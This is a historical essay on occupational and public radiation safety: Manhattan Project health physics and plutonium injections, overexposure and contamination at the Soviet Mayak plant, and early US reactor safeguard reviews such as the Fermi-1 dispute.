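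Before the urine test, the staff had relied on nose swabs. At the end of each day they wiped the inside of every plutonium worker's nostrils with damp filter paper, put the paper in a counter, and questioned anyone whose reading was above 50 counts a minute. The test was crude but had some value. Of the 11 men who had more than 20 high readings, 8 later turned out to have absorbed at least half a microgram of plutonium, compared with 3 of the 11 men who had fewer.

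Portable instruments for detecting contamination came late. A bench or floor needed cleaning if a swab of it gave more than 500 counts a minute, but the first semi-portable detector, which arrived in March 1944, could not register anything below 5,000. Hempelmann and colleagues considered monitoring under control only in June 1945, when a better detector called Poppy became available. Chicago supplied the project's instruments at first, but by 1944 they were so scarce that Los Alamos started a programme to design its own.

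### The first health physicists

Ernest Wollan, a physicist who had studied cosmic rays, led a small group at Chicago responsible for protecting their colleagues from radiation. The group founded a new occupation, health physics. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project* (2017), the name came partly from the need for secrecy and partly from the fact that most of the group were physicists. They developed film badges, which darken with exposure, and pocket meters that workers could read. Herbert Parker worked on the rem, a unit that measures radiation by its biological effect.

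There were no experienced health physicists to hire, so the project had to train its own. Parker, Karl Morgan and two others moved from Chicago to Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, to set up a safety programme. In 1944 Parker and two colleagues then did the same at Hanford, the plutonium factory in Washington State. Stone's division also moved its operations to Oak Ridge that year, partly to help train recruits. Warren had found a desperate shortage of medical staff when he arrived, so he got the Army's Surgeon General to commission and train civilian doctors.

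Physicists were useful because they could measure exposure before it did damage, while doctors mostly had to look for damage that had already happened. Doctors took frequent blood counts, which vary so much between healthy people that a low one proves little, and checked fingerprints for changes in the skin's ridges. At Hanford, every employee was supposed to wear two pocket meters and a film badge, and supervisors regularly moved people from jobs with high radiation to jobs with low radiation. The Manhattan District claimed that such methods gave "complete protection" to the people who worked on the reactor process, but it was judging its own work only a few years after the first exposures.

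### The recovery laboratory in 1945

The system faced its hardest test at Los Alamos in the months before the bomb was ready, when chemists and metallurgists purified plutonium in a wooden building. Engineers cleaned the incoming air to protect the plutonium from dust but left most of the outgoing air unfiltered, so plutonium could escape into the neighbourhood.

The most dangerous job was recovering plutonium from spills, scraps and used equipment. At the busiest times the recovery group worked 12-hour shifts, seven days a week. In one step they stirred hydrogen peroxide into concentrated plutonium solution in an open hood, and the mixture fizzed and threw droplets into the room. Workers knew about the hazard, as far as anyone did, and had signed a promise to follow the safety rules. They wore the respirators available, which did not protect them well. A special mask that gave fairly good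 protection arrived only in July 1945, the month of the first bomb test.

In its progress report for May 1945, the division that ran the work stated that the health situation in the recovery laboratories had become much worse and that better respirators were needed quickly. It added that stopping recovery would more or less stop purification too. Production continued, and a monitoring staff of about 41 worked overtime. The number of contaminated spots that they had cleaned rose from 1,980 in June to 5,347 in August.

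That summer the laboratory took 14 men off recovery work because urine tests showed they were near or over the limit. This is good evidence that the health group changed decisions, since the men had scarce skills and the laboratory would otherwise have kept them on the work. But the group could only remove people from the work, not stop it. The laboratory still had to recover its plutonium, so other people presumably took over some of the exposure. Crawford objected to rotating TNT workers for the same reason.

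Workers also took some shortcuts on their own initiative. In 1944, two metallurgists who wanted to prove their method of making plutonium metal started the process at midnight without telling their supervisors. They contaminated the laboratory and nearby hallways, and both had measurable plutonium in their bodies for decades.

Hempelmann and colleagues followed 25 of the most heavily exposed men for 27 years. They found no illness they could definitely attribute to plutonium, and most of the men were in remarkably good health. Soviet plutonium workers fared far worse a few years later. Still, the study is weak evidence that the wartime precautions were adequate. Finding no bone or lung cancer among 25 men is compatible with a true risk of about 11 percent, and Hempelmann was assessing a programme he had run.

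The wartime tests had also underestimated the exposure. By 1972 new estimates of the plutonium in the men's bodies were usually two to three times the early ones, and 18 of the 25 men were at or above the limit then in force. The highest estimate corresponds to more than 6 micrograms, above even the original limit of 5. One of the men later died of bone cancer, the disease the wartime doctors had feared most, but by 1994 the group had had fewer deaths than average for American men their age.

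Plutonium's chemistry probably saved more of these men than the safety rules did. The gut absorbs very little plutonium, and many plutonium compounds hardly dissolve. Hempelmann and colleagues concluded that if the body took up plutonium as easily as radium, every man in the study would have had a lethal amount. Nobody could have been sure when the work began that the body would absorb so little.

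### Accident figures and two deaths they leave out

Between January 1943 and June 1945, the Manhattan Project had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, this was about 62 percent below the rate in private industry, and the National Safety Council gave the project an award for it. This was an achievement for a programme that built factories quickly and used high voltages, explosives and poisonous gases. Much of the credit belongs to a separate Safety Section, which helped contractors prevent ordinary accidents.

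The figures count people who died or could not work because of an injury at the time, so they measure very little of the harm from radiation. A worker who breathed in plutonium in 1945 and developed cancer in 1970 would not appear in them, and neither would someone who lived near a plant. A project could therefore have an excellent accident record while exposing thousands of people to dangerous doses of radiation.

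The count also ended too early to include the two men who died from sudden, massive doses at Los Alamos. Both were testing how close a plutonium bomb core was to criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone, stacking bricks around a core to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped one onto the core, which set off a burst of radiation, and he died 25 days later. The laboratory then tightened its rules to require at least two people, instruments with audible warnings and a written plan, and it set up a committee to review such experiments.

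Nine months later, Louis Slotin demonstrated a similar experiment with the same core in front of seven other people. He used a screwdriver to keep a metal shell from closing over the core. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. The new rules required witnesses but still let the last safeguard depend on a person's hand. The laboratory ended hand-operated experiments of this kind and moved its staff to remote controls at a safe distance only after Slotin's death. Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so the pressure of the war cannot explain the second death, but the crash programme's habits had continued.

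### Fallout from the first bomb tests

The Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945 was the first explosion of an atomic bomb, and its safety planners had to protect people who did not know they were in danger. Warren, Hempelmann and James Nolan, an Army doctor, practised with a large conventional explosion, surveyed the area from the air and drew up a plan to evacuate nearby towns. Warren was especially worried that a thunderstorm might bring radioactive dust down on people. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves at first dismissed the evacuation plan to preserve secrecy, but later agreed to station troops in the towns as a precaution.

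After the explosion, Warren directed teams that measured radiation around the site. The Army had not warned residents beforehand, and it did not evacuate anyone. Warren then argued against any more tests at the site, and the military looked for a less populated one. His advice therefore changed the decisions about the troops and the site of later tests, but not the date of Trinity or the decision not to warn residents.

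Warren had more influence in 1946, when he was in charge of safety at the tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The second explosion contaminated ships so badly that the Navy gave up trying to clean them, and some officers still ordered their men into unsafe places. Warren urged the military to end the tests early, which contributed to the cancellation of the third. This is the clearest case in these years of a safety officer helping to stop an operation, and it happened after the wartime race had ended.

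### Plutonium injections

To interpret a urine test, the doctors needed to know what share of the plutonium in a person's body came out each day. Data from rats gave only a rough answer. In March 1945 Hempelmann recommended injecting a hospital patient with 1 to 10 micrograms of plutonium, and Oppenheimer forwarded the proposal to Warren with his personal endorsement. The limit for workers was then 5 micrograms and was about to fall to 1.

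Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected 18 patients with plutonium: 11 at Rochester, 3 at Chicago, 3 in California and 1 at Oak Ridge. The injections could not have benefited the patients medically. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission examined 16 of the patients' charts and found evidence of consent in only one, for a patient injected after the Commission began requiring consent. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found that the patients at Rochester and in California never learned they were part of an experiment. One of the California patients was a boy whose family had brought him from Australia for bone cancer treatment.

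The doctors considered the risks and expected no immediate illness from such small amounts of plutonium. Apparently none occurred. They also reasoned that a patient about to die of something else could not develop cancer from the plutonium twenty years later. But not all the patients they chose were dying. Rochester excluded people with cancer because the disease might distort the results, and according to ACHRE, one of its subjects lived until 1975 and another until 1984.

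Langham used the results of the experiments to build a formula that links the plutonium in a person's urine to the amount in the body, and laboratories almost everywhere have used versions of it since 1950. The formula benefited workers, but the patients had taken the risk without knowing it. In the First World War, by contrast, some of the scientists who studied TNT poisoned themselves.

The plutonium injections were a failure of the health organisation itself. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that the medical directors at all the sites had some part in the research, and that Warren's deputy, Hymer Friedell, oversaw the first injection. Warren later said that he had not opposed the experiments but had not been directly involved. The project had made its doctors responsible for protecting people from plutonium, but no one was responsible for protecting patients from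 the doctors' own experiments. The patients' own physicians might have objected, but secrecy was so strict that many did not know what they were injecting.

### What secrecy prevented

Secrecy also made ordinary safety work harder. The Army let related parts of the project share only the information each needed, and the Manhattan District admitted that this alone made it very difficult to avoid duplicating research. Staff had to check that medical findings reached only people authorized to see them. Britain had let its doctors debate TNT poisoning publicly during a war, but no outside specialist could examine the plutonium limit because the element's existence was secret until August 1945.

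After the war, officials also used secrecy to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits. In April 1947 an officer at the Atomic Energy Commission ordered that papers on human experiments stay secret if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to a memo quoted in Ensign and Alcalay's *Duck and Cover(up)*. ACHRE reports that staff at first applied the order even to routine checks on plant workers, until another officer told them to restrict it to deliberate experiments. In 1955 Hempelmann suggested that researchers could follow up on the health of the Commission's workers by pretending to be from a life insurance company, which would have kept the workers from learning why anyone was worried about their health.

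### A profession or a legal defence

Much evidence supports critics' view that the Medical Section existed to keep production going and protect the government from lawsuits. Warren described the medical research as a way to strengthen the government's "medico-legal" position. For the Bikini tests, he set up a Medico-Legal Board to ensure proper safety procedures and to protect the military from liability for accidents. In 1947 he joined a committee that advised the Veterans Administration to create a confidential programme for possible claims from exposed veterans, as ACHRE's *The Atomic Energy Commission and Postwar Biomedical Radiation Research* records.

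One can also argue the opposite, because the project left behind a profession, health physics, that had not existed in 1941. Morgan directed health physics at Oak Ridge until 1972, and Parker stayed at Hanford for the rest of his life. Nose swabs, film badges and Langham's formula remained in use for decades. The Atomic Energy Commission also inherited people who could judge radiation hazards, at about the time it set up a committee to review reactor safety.

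Both views are largely right, because the same measurements served both purposes. A film badge that showed a low dose could reassure a worker and also help defeat a claim in court. When Langham supported the 1-microgram limit, he wrote that it would take care of "the medico-legal aspect" and, more important still in his view, leave only a small chance of poisoning someone. The fear of lawsuits sometimes helped workers, by giving managers a reason to pay for stricter limits and better records. It worked against people's health when the government's safest course was to say nothing, as it was with the patients, the residents near Trinity and the workers whom Hempelmann proposed to deceive.

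## Physicians at the Soviet plutonium plant, 1948–1957

The Soviet Union built its first plutonium plant, now called Mayak, in the southern Urals to catch up with the United States. From 1948, doctors there regularly examined almost every radiation worker, and another service measured each worker's radiation dose. Most workers still received higher doses than the plant's rules allowed, and about 2,000 developed a disease that no one had described before. Mayak is therefore a good test of whether monitoring protects people when the monitors lack authority.

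### A plant built in haste

Lavrenti Beria oversaw the bomb programme for Stalin and pressed constantly for speed. The leaders chose to build on processes that had worked only in experiments and to finish developing them during production, according to *Становление атомной промышленности на Урале в аспекте радиационной безопасности* (Bochkareva, 2020), a history that draws on the plant's archives. *Where Radiobiology Began in Russia* (Kosenko, 2010), a memoir by a doctor who treated people exposed to Mayak's radiation, describes chemists purifying plutonium in a former naval warehouse, where they sat on containers of plutonium concentrate because they were short of chairs.

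The first reactor started in June 1948. Operators shut it down a day later because some uranium fuel slugs had fused to the surrounding graphite, and workers had to bore them out by hand. The plant's director set a special limit of 25 roentgens for this job. When all the reactor staff had reached it, managers asked for volunteers to go in again, and then brought in soldiers. When the fault recurred, the First Main Directorate, the government body in charge of the atomic programme, refused to let the plant stop the reactor for repairs. Corrosion forced a shutdown in January 1949. Beria and his colleagues decided to save the fuel, so the men of the reactor plant pulled out 39,000 radioactive slugs and sorted them by hand. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific leader, inspected slugs himself, which suggests the leaders had not fully grasped the danger.

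Used fuel is most radioactive when it has just left the reactor, because many of the substances in it decay within days or weeks. The plan was to store it for more than 20 days before chemists dissolved it to extract the plutonium. Managers in a hurry did not always wait that long, which raised the chemical workers' doses. Managers also removed changing and decontamination rooms from the building plans against scientists' advice, citing pressure from above. Staff worked in their own clothes and ate in a production building, so they swallowed radioactive material with their food.

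### What the doctors knew

The doctors belonged to Medical Department 71, a unit of the Soviet Health Ministry. Angelina Guskova, a neurologist in her twenties, arrived in 1949 to run one of its wards. She came on an order from the health minister, according to *Медицинское сопровождение работников атомной промышленности и энергетики* (2025), a biographical album from the Burnazyan medical centre in Moscow.

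*Deterministic Effects from Occupational Exposures to Ionizing Radiation* (Wald and Azizova, 2003) reports that the programme of medical examinations and exposure measurements covered more than 95 percent of professional radiation workers. Doctors examined every new employee before work began. Until 1954 they repeated the examination every three months, with a blood count and periodic bone marrow samples. From 1955 to 1960 they repeated it every six months.

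This coverage probably left out many people who did the most dangerous jobs. Wald and Azizova write that Mayak did not routinely use soldiers or prisoners, because the work was secret. But Kosenko quotes a former worker who remembered conscripts mopping up highly radioactive spills with rags and buckets. They received 5 roentgens per entry and 45 over three months before a new team replaced them. Both accounts can be true if the plant did not count these men as radiation workers.

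Mayak also barred medical staff from the workshops of its main plants until the end of 1952, and it kept workers' film badge readings secret from them until about 1954. After an accident, supervisors told Guskova's ward orally that someone might have received too much radiation, and the doctors reported their findings the same way. In one case, workers who had dug a trench in contaminated ground outside the plant became nauseous. Medical staff treated them for food poisoning for several days and sent them back to the trench. Doctors suspected radiation sickness only after the men's skin and blood had changed.

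### Doses and limits

In August 1948 the authorities set a limit of 30 rem a year, about the same as the American limit for gamma rays at the time. *Analysis of Chronic Radiation Sickness Cases* (Kossenko, Akleyev and colleagues, 1994) reports that the limit had been 60 rem since 1946 and fell to 15 in 1953. The memoir by Kosenko, the paper's first author, gives 15 roentgens for the first years, but this is probably the later limit.

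The average doses in the table for the reactor plant come from Standring, Dowdall and Mehli (2008), in *Mayak Health Report*. Those for the chemical plant come from Bochkareva, and those for Mayak as a whole come from *Risk of malignant skin neoplasms in a cohort of workers*.

| Workers | Year | Average external dose (rem) | Annual limit (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor plant | 1949 | 94 | 30 |
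| 600 chemical workers under medical observation | 1950 | 140 | 30 |
| 600 chemical workers under medical observation | 1951 | 190 | 30 |
| Mayak as a whole | 1951 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactor plant | 1957 | 5 | 15 |

The 600 chemical workers probably had some of the worst jobs, while the Mayak-wide average includes people who did much safer work. But high doses were normal at the chemical plant, where 85 percent of the staff exceeded the limit in 1950–1951.

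*Cardiovascular Diseases in the Cohort of Workers First Employed at Mayak PA* (Azizova, Muirhead and colleagues, 2010) followed 12,210 people who started at one of the main plants between 1948 and 1958. Their average total gamma dose was 0.91 gray for men and 0.65 gray for women. A gray is one joule of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. For gamma rays it equals about 100 rem, so the average man received about three years' worth of the 1948 limit. Although Mayak and Hanford, in the United States, had similar limits, total doses were substantially larger at Mayak, according to *Correction of confidence intervals in excess relative risk models*.

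Some recorded doses were false. Glen Reeves, an American doctor who wrote the foreword to Kossenko and colleagues' report, had heard of "administrative" doses, which were figures at or just below the limit that someone recorded when a worker went over it. Scientists also told Reeves privately that they had sometimes left their dosimeters at home when they expected a high dose. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how common either practice was. False recording can't have been universal in the worst years, because the recorded averages were several times the limit. It may have distorted the later figures more, because by then most workers were close enough to the limit for a small reduction to bring them under it.

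Badges also could not measure the plutonium that workers breathed in. Efimov's *Mayak worker dosimetry system* reports that radioactivity in the air of the plutonium workshops was thousands of times the permissible level in the early years. Mayak did not start testing workers' urine for plutonium until October 1958, more than 13 years after Los Alamos had a working test. Azizova and Muirhead's team had a gamma dose for almost everyone in their study but a plutonium measurement for only 30 percent. Doctors eventually diagnosed 123 people with lung scarring from plutonium.

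### Chronic radiation sickness

Without the badge readings, the doctors had to judge exposure from its effects on the body. They had each worker's blood count from before the job began and could track changes. In some workers, white cells and platelets fell steadily over months. These people slept and ate badly, had trouble concentrating and became irritable. They recovered only when they stopped working with radiation. Guskova and her colleague G. D. Baisogolov named the condition chronic radiation sickness to distinguish it from the acute kind, which follows one very large dose. Mayak's doctors had recorded the first cases by early 1949.

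Western specialists found the disease hard to accept, partly because they had never seen workers receive such doses for so long. None of its symptoms is specific to radiation. Still, there is good evidence that it was real, at least for Mayak's own workers. Azizova, Bannikova and colleagues (2020), in *Registry for Chronic Radiation Sickness in a Cohort of Mayak PA Workers*, counted 2,068 cases and found the disease more often in people with higher gamma doses. Before diagnosis, men with the disease had received an average of 0.46 gray a year and women 0.38. Both averages were above the 1948–1953 limit of 0.3 gray, so enforcing that limit would probably have prevented many of the cases.

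### Transfers to clean work

The doctors' findings could get a worker moved to other work. Kosenko quotes a letter from Vladimir Chervinsky, who did construction work at Mayak as a teenager. Chervinsky recalled that operators with a work-related illness moved to light work in a "clean" location at their average pay and could receive two months of treatment in a special ward. Contract workers like Chervinsky did not get these benefits. Soldiers had no right to them either, though doctors treated some for acute radiation sickness.

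It is unclear how many workers the doctors moved to safer work. In 1950–1951, they found abnormal changes in the blood-forming system in 451 of 1,119 workers at the chemical plant and sent 131 people to hospital. If those 131 were all among the 451, about 70 percent of the affected workers did not go to hospital, though the doctors may have moved some of them.

Transfers often came too late. Alexandr Aliev, a chemical worker in his twenties, had a platelet count slightly below normal after three months at the plant. After six months it had fallen by almost three-quarters and he had received 668 roentgens. He then went to hospital and never returned to the chemical plant, but he died 33 months after starting there. Doctors diagnosed another man, Mikhail Gamaziev, with chronic radiation sickness in his first year, but he apparently kept working for several more months. He died of bone marrow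 damage.

Patients whom the doctors did move had better prospects. In *Long-term manifestation of chronic radiation sickness in a human*, Baisogolov, Doshchenko and colleagues examined 115 people with the disease 13 to 16 years after they had worked at the plant. They found that the patients' blood, nerves and circulation had recovered after the exposure ended. The study could not include people who had already died, such as Aliev and Gamaziev.

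The doctors had no power to close a workshop or stop a reactor. The director could raise the dose limit for a repair, and the First Main Directorate could order the work to continue. Workers rarely objected. One reactor engineer could not remember anyone refusing to work in a high radiation field, and said that managers had to hold some people back. As at Los Alamos, transferring a worker meant that a colleague was exposed instead.

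### Why doses fell

Conditions at the reactor plant had become more stable by late 1952. Doses across Mayak fell by more than half in 1953–1954, and by 1958–1960 most were within the limits. Some of this fall could be due to false recording, but the disease figures suggest that most of it was real. Almost 98 percent of the workers who developed chronic radiation sickness had started work there between 1948 and 1954.

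One possible reason for the improvement is that political pressure may have eased in 1953, when Stalin died and Beria fell from power. The reactor plant had begun to improve the year before, but this explanation fits the timing better than a loss of urgency after the first Soviet bomb test, on August 29, 1949. The race continued after that test. In 1951 the government was demanding a sharp increase in plutonium production, and the average dose of the 600 chemical workers was still rising.

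The case for better equipment and more experienced operators is stronger. Conditions for the chemical workers improved greatly in 1959, when Mayak opened a new chemical plant. Bochkareva also says that newer plutonium sites at Krasnoyarsk and Tomsk, which drew on Mayak's experience, avoided overexposing their staff. If so, the Soviet Union could produce plutonium during the arms race without such high doses once its engineers knew how. Airborne plutonium took longer to control. By Efimov's estimates, workers' intake in 1958–1970 was a tenth of the earlier level, but conditions became satisfactory only in 1970.

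The timing is also consistent with pressure from the doctors. They gained access to the workshops at the end of 1952, the dose limit was halved from 1953, and they began to see the badge readings at about the time doses were falling fastest. The thousands of blood counts they had collected by then would have made a strong argument for a lower limit. But the equipment and the operators' skills were improving in the same years, and there is no comparable plant that kept its doctors out for longer, which would have helped to isolate their effect. Most likely, engineering accounted for most of the fall in doses, and medical evidence helped to speed it up. In 1949–1951, when doses were highest, the doctors helped some of their patients but could do little to make the plant safer.

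### The Techa River

Mayak also released radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied water to about 40 villages. The plan allowed up to 10 curies (a unit of radioactivity) a day, but the actual average was about 4,300, and the total reached almost 3 million. The discharge point had no instruments to measure the flow or its radioactivity. Officials justified this by the need for secrecy. According to Kuznetsov's *Засекреченная болезнь*, an official technical council ruled in May 1951 that the plant must clean its waste before discharging it, although the cleaning methods had not advanced beyond laboratory tests.

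Mayak first measured radioactivity in the river in July 1951. The following year, surveyors found 5.4 roentgens an hour on the shore of a pond at Metlino, the nearest village, so six hours there would have exceeded the annual limit for a Mayak worker. The authorities banned people from using the river but kept the reason secret, and at first blamed brucellosis, an infection that people catch from livestock. Many villagers had no well and kept drinking the water. The First Main Directorate's technical council asked the Health Ministry to add something harmless but disgusting to the river to keep people away, but the ministry refused.

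Doctors were not allowed to tell the villagers what was making them ill. There were also too few doctors, and the head of Medical Department 71 told the ministry that the department could not examine both the plant's staff and the villagers. In 1953, visiting doctors examined 578 villagers and found symptoms consistent with radiation exposure in 200. Over the years, doctors diagnosed chronic radiation sickness in 940 people along the river. These diagnoses are much less certain than the plant workers' diagnoses, because nobody had counted the villagers' blood cells before the discharges began. Many villagers also had brucellosis or other infections that cause similar symptoms.

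The authorities moved about 7,500 people away from the Techa River between 1953 and 1960. Most of the harm had happened by then, because about 98 percent of the radioactivity had entered the river between December 1949 and November 1951. In 1953 Mayak's managers proposed moving everyone who lived along the river. In March 1957 D. I. Ilyin, the head of the plant's external radiation monitoring service, advised against moving people from the villages farther downstream. Leaving them there would save at least 70 million rubles, and the ministry agreed.

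### The 1957 explosion

Mayak stored its most radioactive liquid waste in underground steel tanks that needed constant cooling. Several instruments that measured the liquid's temperature and level had failed in the first years of operation. On the afternoon of September 29, 1957, a technician saw yellow smoke coming from the tanks. Four men in gas masks went down to look for an electrical fault, found the corridor extremely hot, turned on the ventilation and left. Soon after, one tank exploded with the force of 70 to 100 tons of TNT. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Roughly 90 percent fell on the site, and the rest drifted over the countryside. The accident is named after the nearby town of Kyshtym.

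The medical service could hardly have prevented this, because workers' blood counts don't show whether a tank is overheating. The plant had concentrated on producing plutonium and paid little attention to the chemistry of its waste.

The authorities acted faster than they had on the Techa. Buldakov and colleagues report that the 1,150 people in the most contaminated area left within ten days, after an average dose of 52 rem. More than 9,000 others waited between eight months and almost two years to leave. For the clean-up, officials set limits of 2 roentgens a shift and 25 in total. Thorough medical examinations of Mayak's own employees later found no radiation sickness. But construction soldiers made up more than 60 percent of the clean-up workforce, and nobody knows what happened to most of them.

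In 1992 Vasily Utkin, who had guarded the site as a conscript after the explosion, wrote to Kosenko's clinic because local doctors had dismissed his headaches and painful joints. The clinic examined him, but its doctors still had no right to attribute his illnesses to the radiation.

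## The US committee on reactor safety since 1947

In June 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee to find the dangers of a reactor before anyone built it, whereas Mayak's doctors could usually detect harm only after it had begun. The Commission had mixed motives for listening to the committee, because it also developed and tested nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it had to encourage a private nuclear industry while protecting the public from its accidents. *Controlling the Atom*, by Mazuzan and Walker, describes a persistent effort to keep the public safe without rules that would hold back the industry's growth.

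The first chairman of the Reactor Safeguard Committee was Edward Teller, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and did not oppose nuclear technology. According to *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*, a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses American reactors, Teller recalled that the committee was "about as popular—and also necessary—as a traffic cop". In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission merged it with a second committee that had advised on reactor sites since 1950, forming the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which still exists.

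### Trials on paper

Engineers usually learn a lot from the failures of early machines. Teller thought reactor designers could not learn this way because a single failure might be catastrophic, so "the trials had to be on paper". In the mid-1950s, *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, by McCullough, Mills and Teller, explained how reactors differed from other machines.

One reason was that a reactor's power could rise too fast for an operator to respond. In a chain reaction, each generation of neutrons produces the next. Most neutrons appear at once, but the fuel releases a small share after a delay, which normally keeps changes in power slow enough to control. If the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, power multiplies by 2.7 in roughly the length of one generation divided by the fractional increase in neutrons per generation. In a large reactor of the time, a generation lasted about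 a thousandth of a second. If each generation had 1% more neutrons than the last, power would multiply by 2.7 every tenth of a second and by about 1,000 in 0.7 seconds.

The other reason was the amount of radioactive material inside. A day after shutdown, a reactor that had been producing 250 megawatts of heat would still contain as much radioactivity as 300 tons of radium. The material it produced in a year could contaminate a layer of air 1,000 kilometers on each side and one kilometer deep up to the limit then considered tolerable. McCullough and his co-authors feared that a runaway reactor would break open, or set off a chemical explosion, and let this material out, though they did not expect it to explode like an atomic bomb. They also distinguished between workers, who had knowingly accepted some risk, and neighbors, who had not.

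The committee asked each designer to write a "hazard summary report" describing the worst plausible accident and showing that the design could prevent it or limit its effects. North Carolina State College, which wanted to build the first civilian reactor on its campus, had to consider a runaway reaction, fire, sabotage, earthquakes and leaks. The college chose a design in which the chain reaction weakened as the reactor heated up, and surrounded the reactor with very dense concrete.

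The college could start building once it had dealt with the most important safety questions, but the Commission withheld the fuel until the college had answered the rest and passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. Withholding the fuel gave the reviewers leverage, because the college could not run the reactor without answering their questions. The method's weakness was that someone had to decide which accidents were plausible, and the report could not cover an accident that nobody had imagined.

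### From distance to containment

Early reactor designers could not be sure of preventing a release of radioactive material, so the committee relied on distance. Its 1950 report, WASH-3, proposed an exclusion area around each reactor where nobody would live. The radius in miles was 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's thermal power in kilowatts. Thermal power is the heat a reactor produces, which is about three times the electricity a modern plant gets from it.

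A reactor with a thermal power of 1,000 megawatts produces 1,000,000 kilowatts of heat. The square root of 1,000,000 is 1,000, so the exclusion radius is 10 miles.

| Reactor | Thermal power | Radius under the 1950 formula |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State College | 10 kilowatts | 0.03 miles (about 170 feet) |
| Fermi-1, Michigan | 300 megawatts | 5.5 miles |
| Worked example | 1,000 megawatts | 10 miles |
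| Oyster Creek, New Jersey | 1,600 megawatts | 12.6 miles |

Because the radius grows with the square root of power, the area grows in proportion to power. Each megawatt requires about 0.3 square miles, so the reactor in the worked example needs 314 square miles of empty land. This requirement was manageable for a few government reactors in the desert, and the committee's caution helped persuade the Commission to open a remote testing station in Idaho in 1949. But the requirement was a serious problem for power companies, which wanted plants close to their customers.

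General Electric planned a naval test reactor at West Milton, New York, on a site too small for the formula, and proposed to enclose it in a steel sphere 225 feet across. The committee accepted the sphere in place of some of the distance, and power companies later used containment buildings for the same purpose. In 1961 the Commission proposed site rules that limited the radiation dose a person at the boundary could receive after a serious accident. A company could meet the limit with a larger site, or with a tighter building, water sprays and filters that kept more of the radioactivity inside. American power plants generally ended up with exclusion areas less than a mile in radius.

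*The enduring legacy of ACRS* (Nuclear News, 2023), a friendly history by an adviser to the committee, recounts how its members began to doubt containment in the mid-1960s, as companies proposed much larger reactors. If a reactor lost its cooling water and the emergency cooling also failed, the fuel could melt and breach the containment building. The committee pressed manufacturers for better emergency cooling. General Electric responded in August 1966, during the review of its Dresden-3 plant, by adding a second system to flood the core and another to lower the pressure so that the pumps could deliver water. Later that year, Westinghouse introduced tanks that could supply emergency water.

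This is good evidence that the committee was effective, since the design changed after it objected. Manufacturers might eventually have made the same changes anyway, but they made them during the committee's reviews. The committee's 1964 report on the Connecticut Yankee plant was also the first to call for a study of what would happen if pressure shot a control rod out of the core. Designers of large reactors then limited how much any one rod could affect the reaction, or added a mechanical restraint.

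The committee was less willing to hold up a plant over a problem that affected the whole industry. In 1965 its members worried that the steel vessel around a reactor's core might fail. They debated whether to raise this in their review of the Dresden-2 reactor. They decided to warn the industry about pressure vessels in a separate general report and to support construction of Dresden-2, which was then approved.

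### The Fermi-1 dispute

In 1956 a group of power companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build Fermi-1, a fast breeder reactor, on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was designed to produce more fuel than it used, and was far more complex than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. Foreign competition added to the pressure to approve it. Britain was about to open its Calder Hall nuclear plant, and some members of Congress feared that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union.

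The committee told the Commission in an internal report that there was too little information to be confident the reactor would not endanger the public. It doubted that the companies could resolve the problems in time for their planned operating licence and urged the Commission to expand its own experiments on fast breeders. The committee had done what a review body should do by identifying a gap in knowledge before construction and proposing a way to fill it.

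Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the Commission, which was legally required to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Committee members learned of the safety concerns during hearings. They also learned that the Commission's chairman planned to attend the groundbreaking while his agency was still deciding whether to allow construction. The Commission would give them the safety report only if they kept it confidential, and it refused to give the state of Michigan a copy at all.

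The Commission was more optimistic than its advisers, and the companies had agreed to run tests on the questions the advisers had raised. The Commission therefore issued a construction permit, adding the word "conditional" to stress that the companies would have to resolve the remaining doubts before operating the reactor. The review led to some extra tests and this condition, but it did not delay construction until the doubts were resolved. The advisers had expertise and access to the design, but they could not stop the project or tell the public that the Commission had overruled them.

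### Publication, the courts and a partial meltdown

In 1957 Congress made the committee a permanent body that the Atomic Energy Commission could not abolish. It also required publication of the committee's reports on licensing cases and a public hearing on every reactor application. Nuclear News describes the law as a response to the Commission's conduct over the Fermi-1 reactor. These provisions were part of the Price-Anderson Act, which also helped the nuclear industry grow by limiting its liability for an accident to $560 million.

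The committee still had no authority to stop a reactor, but the Commission could no longer overrule it in secret. If the Commission approved a reactor despite a critical report, opponents could read the report and use it at the hearing. Publication also protected the reviewers by making it much harder to quietly abolish or ignore the committee.

Hearings could stop a project even when the committee was fairly satisfied. In 1964 it reviewed a reactor proposed for Malibu, California, and was the first to ask whether such a plant could survive a tsunami after a major earthquake. Consultants disagreed about how high the water might rise, and the committee declined to settle the question. It concluded that the plant would be adequately protected if the company raised and waterproofed its emergency power supplies and made them large enough. Opponents contested the project, partly over its earthquake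 design, and the company never built the reactor.

Labor unions led by the United Auto Workers had meanwhile gone to court over Fermi-1. They argued that the Commission had to find that a reactor could run safely at its site before allowing construction. An appeals court agreed in 1960, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision seven to two in June 1961, allowing the Commission to leave the final safety finding until the operating licence. Justice William O. Douglas warned in dissent that the momentum would favor the company once it had spent millions on construction. Douglas had a point, because refusing an operating licence would have meant writing off a finished reactor.

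Fermi-1 started up in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a loose zirconium plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to the core, and fuel in two assemblies partly melted. The operators shut the reactor down, and no dangerous release of radioactivity reached the public. The plate was part of a safety feature added late, reportedly at the committee's request.

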